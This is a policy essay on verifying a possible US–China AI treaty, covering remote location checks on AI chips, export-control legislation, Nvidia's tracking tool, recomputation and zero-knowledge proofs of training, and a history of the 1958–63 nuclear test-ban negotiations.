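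The server measures the distance to whichever device holds the key. If someone extracts the key and copies it to a cheap computer in Malaysia, that computer can answer on time while the chip works in China. Forwarding each question from Malaysia to the real chip would fail because the round trip takes too long. The method is therefore only as reliable as the chip's tamper resistance. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by measurable physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. To verify a treaty, fingerprinting would have to tell millions of chips apart, including chips that a government had studied to imitate them.

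The server also cannot locate a chip that is switched off, in a crate or disconnected from the internet. A missing reply is suspicious only if a register shows that the chip should be responding. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper in which the American think tank IAPS set out the delay method for AI chips, therefore suggested combining the method with a central register.

### Export controls as the customer

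The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, which makes smuggling profitable. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many chips are smuggled. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a tracking law, cites an estimate of 140,000 in 2024. NBC News reported that a single case in March 2026 involved $2.5 billion of chips. Either amount would matter to a treaty, since the activity that Baker and colleagues want to detect needs only thousands of chips running for several months.

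The main legislative response is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms", such as periodic location checks, before export. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

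That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that requires less than the debate about tracking suggests. Under the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a mechanism, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count as one. The department could therefore satisfy the law without any remote tracking. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would give a cheat time to prepare.

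Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December 2026, but its prospects were good. Its supporters want it included in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, although congressional leaders had yet to release the final text. At a hearing that day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

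In December 2025, before the law required it, Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, which was optional at first. The tool uses server data and communication delays to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

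The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each is as powerful as two or three H100s, together they probably make up less than 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts or which chips it covers.

Whether chip tracking is feasible seems close to settled, at least for commercial use. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

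Knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, where a location check would have found nothing wrong. A Commerce Department rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that overseas data centres now need an American licence to supply Chinese firms with more than a set amount of computing power. A treaty that limited use would also need a way to identify who is using the chips.

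### What early work has bought

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought remote location checks would probably not be feasible for at least two years. Nvidia announced a commercial product 13 months later. Their estimate was for chips secure enough to resist a state, which still don't exist, so Nvidia's product doesn't refute it. But engineers had built and started to deploy the basic method without any treaty negotiator asking for it. The objection that verification research stalls without demand from negotiators is therefore too general, because the research can proceed if somebody else wants the result.

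Enforcing export controls also provides experience that a laboratory can't. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods that a later AI agreement could use, and treaty inspectors would benefit from knowing beforehand about tricks like the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Enforcement agencies also have to find out which checks they can afford. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay measurements as a continuous first check, then video or a site visit if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially with AI.

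A register of AI chips needs almost no research, but delay makes it harder to compile. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, distributors and a scattered network of small resellers. The longer a chip circulates without a record, the harder it is to trace, and forged paperwork adds to the difficulty. Suppose governments eventually find 99 per cent of the world's AI chips. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year from about 50 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027, the missing 1 per cent is 500,000 then and about 3 million two years later. Both figures are far above the thousands that worry Baker and colleagues, so governments would still need other checks even if the register were 99 per cent complete.

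Nvidia could add remote location checks to some chips after sale with a software update, whereas retrofitting a tamper-resistant enclosure requires physical access to each chip. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the change would take Nvidia little work because the chips already have the necessary communication hardware. However, Voltgrid News reports that the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Smugglers are also unlikely to install the update. This strengthens the case for recording chips before sale, which depends more on law and administration than on research.

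### A tool for catching smugglers

A government enforcing export controls wants different things from a location check than two rival governments would.

| | US export controls | A US–China treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has this chip gone to China? | Is every chip in a declared building? |
| Precision needed | Usually a country | A single site |
| Chips covered | American chips sent abroad | Both countries' chips, including those at home |
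| Likely cheat | A company seeking profit | A government with its own laboratories |
| Who must trust the result | The US government | Both governments |

Limited coverage may be the most serious problem in the table. The House version of the Chip Security Act applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would not cover the large stock inside the United States, which China would most want to check. It also would not cover Chinese-designed chips. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, and an Nvidia update could not make those chips report their location.

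The security standards differ by a similar margin. Avellar and Grunewald think a method can be useful if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if some smugglers get through. Scher and Thiergart assume a government willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and want treaty checks to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

A treaty could make location checks more precise by requiring a landmark server inside each declared data centre. A reply within 0.1 milliseconds would place the chip within 15 km of the server, if the chip could sign its reply that fast. But inspectors who can install a server in the building can probably count the chips too, so the remote method would mainly save them repeat visits.

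The existing tools would suit an agreement to police chip buyers much better than a treaty between Washington and Beijing, which would have to police the producers themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement of the first kind, in which the countries that produce advanced chips would control who gets them, as the United States does now, with remote location checks supporting an audited register.

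### Chinese objections

China's internet regulator objected to tracking before any American law required it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In its notice the regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

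A year later the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the defence bill. Its spokesperson Liu Chang accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu spoke about harm to companies and supply chains, not about tracking in particular.

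Both were reactions to controls that one country imposes on another, so they don't show that China would refuse a system that applied equally to both countries. They do suggest that a treaty tool based on Fleet Intelligence would start at a disadvantage. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, an early report, described a system that measures delay to servers run by Nvidia, and the audits are for an American agency. Beijing would have to trust both the servers and the audits. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group, also argues that mandatory location features would create new weaknesses in the chips for attackers to exploit.

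Some of the next proposals would make the problem worse by turning a location check into a means of control. Foster plans a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which a system would verify before the chip could connect. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes separate hardware that uses the mobile network to locate a chip and can act against it if it is outside its permitted region. This feature is sensible if the aim is to make stolen chips worthless, but in a treaty it would give a rival a possible way to switch off a country's data centres. Negotiators might have to spend the first months of a short political window establishing that the tool cannot do that.

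## Proving what a training run did

A register can show which building holds a set of AI chips, but a treaty that limits training also needs a way to establish what the chips computed. If the operator declares the code, data and finished model for each training run, a verifier can test the declaration by re-running a sample of the work on trusted machines. This takes fairly little computing, but the developer's secrets have to enter machines that a rival also relies on. Alternatively, the operator can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. The developer then keeps its secrets, but producing a proof for a whole run would take far more computing than the training itself.

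### Re-running a sample

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in a long series of small steps. Each step depends only on the current state of the run, the code and the next batch of data. Anyone who has these can repeat a short stretch of the run without repeating the rest.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, turned this into a proposal for verifying treaties. It adapts proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021, in which a developer keeps a record of training that others can replay. Shavit's version works like this:

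1. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally logs a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of every run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights at intermediate stages.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect hashes of their snapshots.
4. For each snapshot, the operator has to produce a matching transcript, also in hashed form so that it reveals nothing yet.
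5. The two sides then securely re-run parts of the transcript to check that the declared training leads to those weights.

A snapshot that doesn't match any transcript is evidence of an undeclared run, so the method can help detect hidden training on known chips as well as false descriptions of declared runs.

Shavit presented this as a high-level design with a list of unsolved problems. Later proposals have mostly kept the sampling and changed how the verifier gets the evidence. In Cankaya's system overview, the hashes come from network taps, so the verifier doesn't have to trust firmware on the chips. When the verifier picks a hash, the operator must produce the data it was computed from in a secure room.

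A sample is enough because the operator has to commit to the whole record before learning which parts the verifier will choose. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The arithmetic is the same as for inspecting tamper-evident enclosures. If 1 per cent of segments are false, checking 300 finds at least one false segment with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. 300 checks are enough for a run of any length.

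Even 1 per cent of a frontier run is a lot of computing. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and 1 per cent of that is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A verifier needs about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of catching a cheat who falsifies only 0.1 per cent of segments.

The cost of each check depends on how often the operator saves the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put one saved copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B at about 810 gigabytes. For an imagined run of a million steps, that gives:

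| Weights saved every | Segments | 300 segments as a share of the run | Storage for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 30% | 810 terabytes |
| 100 steps | 10,000 | 3% | 8,100 terabytes |
| 10 steps | 100,000 | 0.3% | 81,000 terabytes |

Real storage would be several times larger, because replaying a training step also requires the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping only the last 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes for the weights alone. The auditor then has to make each request during the run.

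Jin, Zhang and colleagues have measured something close to this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Their system records intermediate results and later re-runs sampled blocks in trusted hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the system slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent and, for a model with 14 billion weights, stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. That is tolerable for an audit but expensive for a company to sustain all year.

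The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false segment it checks. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. Replaying the declared work also doesn't reveal work that the operator didn't declare. Power meters can help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing, but only with a good model of how efficiently an honest run uses its chips. Baker and colleagues count building that model as another open problem.

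### When honest machines disagree

Even when nobody cheats, two machines can run the same program on the same data and get slightly different answers, because computers round after each addition and so the order of the additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. AI chips split each sum into thousands of parts, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling together.

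*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely next word.

A verifier could allow for this by accepting near matches, but the tolerance is hard to set. If it is too loose, cheating can go undetected. If it is so tight that 1 per cent of honest segments fail, an honest operator faces the same 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. Cankaya warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and that deterrence weakens if cheats can pass off violations as faults.

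DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", is a way to set the tolerance when checking the output of a finished model. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. In DiFR, the operator and the verifier generate these random numbers from the same seed, so chance no longer explains a different choice. The verifier then:

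1. feeds the operator's output through its own copy of the model;
2. works out which token it would have picked at each position;
3. records zero if the tokens match, and otherwise how far the operator's token fell short of the verifier's choice;
4. averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold, which it has set by running known honest machines.

In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether DiFR could detect an operator who had secretly compressed the model to 4-bit numbers. With 300 tokens of output, the average gap was larger for a compressed model than for an honest one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Small changes were harder to detect when the honest machines used different kinds of chip, because the threshold then had to allow for more variation.

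DiFR covers inference (running a finished model), not training. Training is harder to verify because a rounding difference in one step changes the weights that go into the next, so repeating a run can produce different weights even if nobody cheated.

The alternative is to remove the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated inference on Nvidia chips gives bit-for-bit identical results if the model, chip type, software and number of simultaneous requests stay the same. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts the exact output of several types of Nvidia chip, and tested it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. A Chinese verifier could in principle run such a program on Chinese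 processors to check an American company's work, though this would be much slower than using an AI chip.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. Larger runs often split single layers of the model between chips, and the existing settings for repeatability then reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64 to 89 per cent. They propose new software for this case. This looks like a solvable engineering problem, but until somebody solves it, exact replay of the largest runs would be slow.

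### Proof without disclosure

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, define a zero-knowledge proof of training as one showing that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, while revealing nothing more about either. Most of the systems for large models work roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the weights and data, so that nobody can change them later.
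2. Software translates the training step into a huge set of equations. Functions that are awkward to write as equations become look-ups in a table of correct answers.
3. The developer works out every intermediate value in the equations and commits to those as well.
4. The verifier sends random challenges. In a technique called sumcheck, each challenge halves the size of the claim that remains to be checked, so a claim about a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A false claim has almost no chance of surviving them all.
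5. The developer "opens" the commitments at a few points, which proves that its answers came from the committed data.

The developer has to do almost all of the computation. The equations use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, often 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic on 8 or 16 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value.

Xia and colleagues published the newest measurements in November 2026. They ran the software from *VeriLoRA* (2025), which proves single steps of LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. All the proofs ran on one Nvidia A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

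| Model size (weights) | Input length (tokens) | Time to prove one step | Time to check the proof | Slowdown against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 | 38 s | 12 s | 5,000-fold |
| 7 billion | 512 | 76 s | 18 s | 9,000-fold |
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 253 s | 40 s | 11,100-fold |
| 13 billion | 2,048 | 327 s | 47 s | Not measured |

The slowdown estimates are uncertain. The 11,100-fold figure implies that an ordinary training step took 0.023 seconds, but a full step on a model that size needs nearly 6 × 10¹³ operations, which would take an A100 at least 0.18 seconds at top speed, so the comparison may have left out part of the work. *VeriLoRA*'s own figures, as Xia and colleagues summarise them, give a slowdown of about 1,000-fold. A range of 1,000- to 11,000-fold is therefore safer than either number.

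Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384 H100 chips. Meta would have needed about 16 million H100s at the bottom of that range, and 180 million at the top, to prove every step as fast as the model trained. Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Even 180 million is probably too low, since full training changes all the weights and Llama is 30 times bigger than the largest model in the table. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training with proofs would take about 500,000 times as much computation, which would mean about 8 billion chips.

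Sampling greatly reduces the computing needed for proofs. If the developer commits to every step but proves only a random 300 out of a million, the proofs take between 0.3 and 3.3 times as much computing as the run itself, using the same range. Xia and colleagues call this "commit first, prove later". They regard it as a research problem because nobody yet knows how low the overhead of constant commitments can be or how much data the developer would have to store.

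Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues extend the idea with a design in which the developer hashes intermediate results throughout training while network taps independently record the traffic between servers. When an auditor picks a step, the developer re-runs it on its own chips and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation agree with both records. The proof covers the rounded arithmetic that the chips performed, whereas earlier systems prove a whole-number approximation. The researchers estimate that the commitments and exact repeatability would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, not counting the proofs.

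The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, in mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose chips. Nobody has measured the design's overall performance, and the paper lists thirteen open problems. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the model handles each token. Many leading models use both.

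Research on inference suggests that proving time can fall quickly. A 2024 system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. In 2026 the company Attestable reported 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion weights. That is 20 times faster on a model more than twice as large, although Attestable used a newer chip and the two systems differ in other ways.

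Other results are less encouraging. Xia and colleagues made four successive changes to zkLLM that should have sped it up, but the total time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because the gains and losses cancelled out. The version of the code they used also had a bug that would let someone alter the model's weights without making the proof fail. The bug is in the software rather than the mathematics, but a treaty would depend on the software.

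A sound proof establishes only the statement it was written to prove. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a company chooses weights that make a large model do only the work of a much smaller one, then truthfully proves that the "large" model ran. For training, the statement must also describe the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that existing proofs reveal this procedure, which is often a trade secret. The design from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps it private, but the two sides then need another way to establish that the procedure obeys the treaty.

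Some researchers avoid proving the training process. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how the model scored. Proving the main operations for a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long training lasted. The method could support a rule about what models can do, but not one about which data or how much computing went into them. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes checking that a data centre is doing no frontier training. The check relies on a property that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. If this works, verifying an agreement to stop such training would require much less than a full record of each run.

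### What the pilots have published

Amodo's one-rack pilot uses Nvidia H200 chips and does its recomputation with DiFR. The firm is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use, and wiping memory so that secrets don't remain on a machine after an audit. Its 2026 account of the project describes these parts but gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. Outsiders can already examine DiFR, because its researchers have released their code and test results. DiFR checks inference, so the pilot as described tests whether a data centre is running the model it declared, and checking training would require more.

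Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a testbed with H100 servers inside a government-funded European research institute. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out unusually strict rules. The institute's red team, which tries to defeat the checks, writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance. Lucid and the institute agreed before testing on how to publish the results, including negative findings, according to Amodo's account. The servers also carry the institute's live work, which should expose false alarms that laboratory tests would miss. So far Lucid has published the rules but no results.

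Lucid Computing also offers researchers free space at a site in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* describes a single cabinet there, with no guarantee of AI chips. That is enough to test power meters and cabling but not to replay a training run.

Either pilot would be useful if it measured how often the checks miss cheating and how often they wrongly flag an honest operator over months of normal work. The results could persuade engineers in both countries that a method is sound, but neither company mentions a Chinese partner, so the Chinese government would still have to decide whether to trust the equipment.

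### A data centre that both sides trust

To re-run part of a training run, a verifier needs the developer's weights, code and data, which are among the most valuable secrets a company or country has. The proposed solution is to use a data centre that both governments trust. The developer's government has to be sure that nothing leaks, and the other government has to be sure that the machines would not produce a false match.

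The cluster needed to replay the segments could be small and quick to build. In the example where 300 segments make up 0.3 per cent of a run, a cluster with 1 per cent of the original chips could replay them in about a third of the time the run took. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means about 160 H100s, which a competent company could install within months. Scher and Thiergart's "years of collaboration" would instead be spent agreeing on who supplies the chips, who guards the building and who may repair a broken server. The choice of chips also brings back the problem of hidden backdoors.

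Cankaya's overview describes a design meant to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. Computers from different suppliers repeat the calculation and compare answers, so a rigged computer from one side would give a different answer from the others. The evaluation room is inside the operator's data centre, with no connection to any outside network, and confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Only a short result in an agreed format goes out, and the operator gets a copy of everything sent. These restrictions would leave a spying computer no way to send out what it had learned.

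This replaces trust in chips with trust in walls, cables and guards, which governments have more experience inspecting. It seems to me the most promising way to shorten the delay. But an American company would probably still have to load its best model onto a Chinese-approved computer and trust that the isolation and memory wipe both work. Cankaya presents the system as a working draft and asks security specialists to point out its flaws. If zero-knowledge proofs become practical, Cankaya would use them instead of the room.

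### Science, engineering and trust

The parts of the problem are slow for different reasons:

| Part | Main cause of delay | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps that keep up with training | Engineering | The components exist, but someone has to match the traffic to the calculation, and taps between servers miss the fast links inside them |
| Exact replay of inference | Mostly solved | Operators need to log a few settings and avoid certain routines |
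| Exact replay of the largest training runs | Engineering | Repeatable software is still slow when chips share a layer |
| Recognising runs designed to pass a partial check | Science | Nobody has a general test for deceptive code and data |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of frontier training | Science, then engineering | Full proofs cost too much, and the sampled designs have open problems |
| A place to replay secret work | Trust | Both governments have to accept the same facility |
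| Responding to a mismatch | Trust | Pilots can measure error rates, but governments have to agree what counts as a violation |

More money and AI systems that write and test software could greatly shorten the times in the engineering rows, and one country can do that work alone. I expect a well-funded team would have recomputation working on a medium-sized training run within a year or two. Getting both governments to accept the evaluation room could easily take longer. In the terms used earlier, recomputation has a fairly small *R* and a large *C*, so starting early helps mainly if Chinese engineers join the tests or build their own version.

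Research on zero-knowledge proofs may take many years, but a Chinese laboratory can check the mathematics and run its own verification software without trusting anyone in America. Designs that rely on network taps still need some shared confidence in hardware, though much less than a shared data centre would. Of all the methods so far, zero-knowledge proofs are the one where private research, begun long before any talks, would remove the largest part of the delay, but also the one where nobody can promise that the research will succeed.

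## The nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963

In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Some AI proposals cite Project Vela, the American research programme that followed, as a precedent for starting verification research before a treaty.

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to settle the technical questions first. In April 1958 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that "with the practicalities already worked out" a political agreement could take effect very soon after ratification. His reasoning is close to the modern argument from lead times. As Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), Khrushchev objected that technical experts couldn't solve a political problem, but agreed a month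 later to let them meet.

### A network designed from one explosion

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. They soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and the sea, which give off sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground test traps its debris, so only the seismic waves reach distant instruments, and earthquakes make those too. The experts had data from a single contained underground explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.)

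The scientists planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should first record a drop. The Western scientists wanted a clear reading from at least five stations. Since weak signals don't travel far, identifying smaller explosions required many more stations.

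In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty), Richards and Zavales (1996) describe the bargaining over the size of the network. Soviet scientists proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 per cent of events of 1 kiloton or more. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and about 10 ships, which was supposed to identify 90 per cent of events of 5 kilotons or more. According to Scoville's CIA account of the conference, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, each post might need about 30 specialists plus supporting staff.

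Each year, between 20 and 100 events of at least 5 kilotons would still be unexplained, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. With that limitation, the experts declared the system technically feasible on 21 August. Treaty negotiations began on 31 October.

### New data and the big hole

That October the United States also carried out more underground tests in the Hardtack II series. In January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviet side that the new data made small explosions look much harder to identify. They said the Geneva network would reach its 90 per cent standard only at about 20 kilotons, rather than 5.

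A second setback came from Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND. Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a test ban, had suggested studying how a country might hide an underground test. A normal underground explosion permanently deforms the rock around it. If the bomb explodes inside a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this effect, called cavity decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300.

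Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959 to discuss the new evidence. They could not even agree on how strong a signal an explosion makes. For a yield of *Y* kilotons, they proposed different formulas for the seismic magnitude *M*:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

At 1 kiloton log *Y* is zero, so the formulas give 3.65 and 4.2. That difference matters because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The American scientists estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000. The dispute was mostly about small tests, because the formulas differ by only 0.1 at 22 kilotons, the size of the largest Hardtack II underground test.

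The Soviet scientists got their result partly by leaving out stations with unusually weak readings, and their American colleagues accused them of distorting the numbers. Barth found no evidence in the records that either group was arguing in bad faith, but on each disputed point the scientists divided by nationality. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a ban, helped Latter present cavity decoupling, so the idea was not just a political invention.

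### The Berkner panel and the start of Vela

The January data also led the White House to ask for help from seismologists. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner to improve the Geneva network without adding more staffed posts. Its first findings, in the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, include four methods that existing technology could support:

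- putting about 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10;
- lowering instruments into deep holes, away from surface noise;
- placing unattended stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions;
- studying surface waves, which spread along the ground instead of through the Earth's interior.

The panel also concluded that seismology had received less support than many other sciences, and that vigorous research would certainly bring improvements nobody could yet predict. In March it called for a single, centrally directed research programme, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959). It proposed spending about $18 million a year on better instruments and research, plus $12 million a year for two years on test explosions. American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support.

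The Defense Department began the programme that became Vela on 2 September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). That was ten months after treaty negotiations opened and almost four years before they produced a treaty. Vela is therefore a precedent for research that begins before a treaty exists but after someone has asked for it. The negotiators already had a rule in mind and a proposed monitoring network, and the Berkner panel's job was to fix that network's shortcomings.

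Demand from the negotiations also explains why funding grew so quickly. In May 1960 Eisenhower announced a major expansion of Vela's seismic branch "to support these negotiations", as Bates put it in *Vela Uniform*. Spending rose from $10 million in one fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next. AI verification research has never had a comparable budget increase.

Vela also served American intelligence, which wanted to know about Soviet tests whether or not there was a treaty. The programme paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, a history of the network, the United States presented it to host countries as basic science without disclosing its full surveillance purpose. Funding continued after the talks failed to ban underground tests. In 1968 the United States agreed to pay for a large seismic array in Norway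 to develop methods for a future comprehensive ban, as Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments could reduce the number of unexplained events, but the two governments still had to agree on how many of those events inspectors could investigate on site. The Soviet government saw inspections as an opportunity for spying, while the American government wanted enough of them to deter cheating.

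| Date | American figure for inspections a year in the Soviet Union | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 | No quota offered |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the 12–20 proposed before | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The last row is from Daley and the others are from Richards and Zavales. Research probably helped lower the American figure, since Vela was finding fewer suspicious earthquakes than expected. But the Cuban Missile Crisis had also made both governments more willing to compromise.

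The figure of 20 came from a proposal to inspect about 30 per cent of unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more. By August 1962 Vela's data suggested that the Soviet Union would have only 10 to 15 such events a year. Thirty per cent of that is 3 to 4.5 inspections, close to the Soviet offer. The United States had by then dropped the 4.75 threshold and wanted to ban smaller tests too, so it had a reason to ask for more, but its figure of seven did not follow from the original formula.

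A simple calculation shows what the four extra inspections would have bought. Suppose there are 15 unexplained earthquakes a year and inspectors choose sites at random:

| Secret tests in a year | Chance of visiting at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 44% |
| 3 | 44% | 80% |

Real inspectors would improve their chances by choosing the most suspicious events, but they might also visit the site of a deep explosion and find nothing. Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but the calculation can't show whether a 44 per cent chance of a visit is enough to deter a government.

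The two governments never agreed on the number. In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators met in Moscow, made a last brief attempt at a comprehensive ban, and then gave up. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August, bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It has no verification provisions because each side expected to monitor the other with its own instruments. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

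### Could earlier research have saved the ban?

Richards and Zavales think the perceived weakness of seismology "helped strongly" to prevent a comprehensive ban, and that American advisers were far too pessimistic. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. By the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network.

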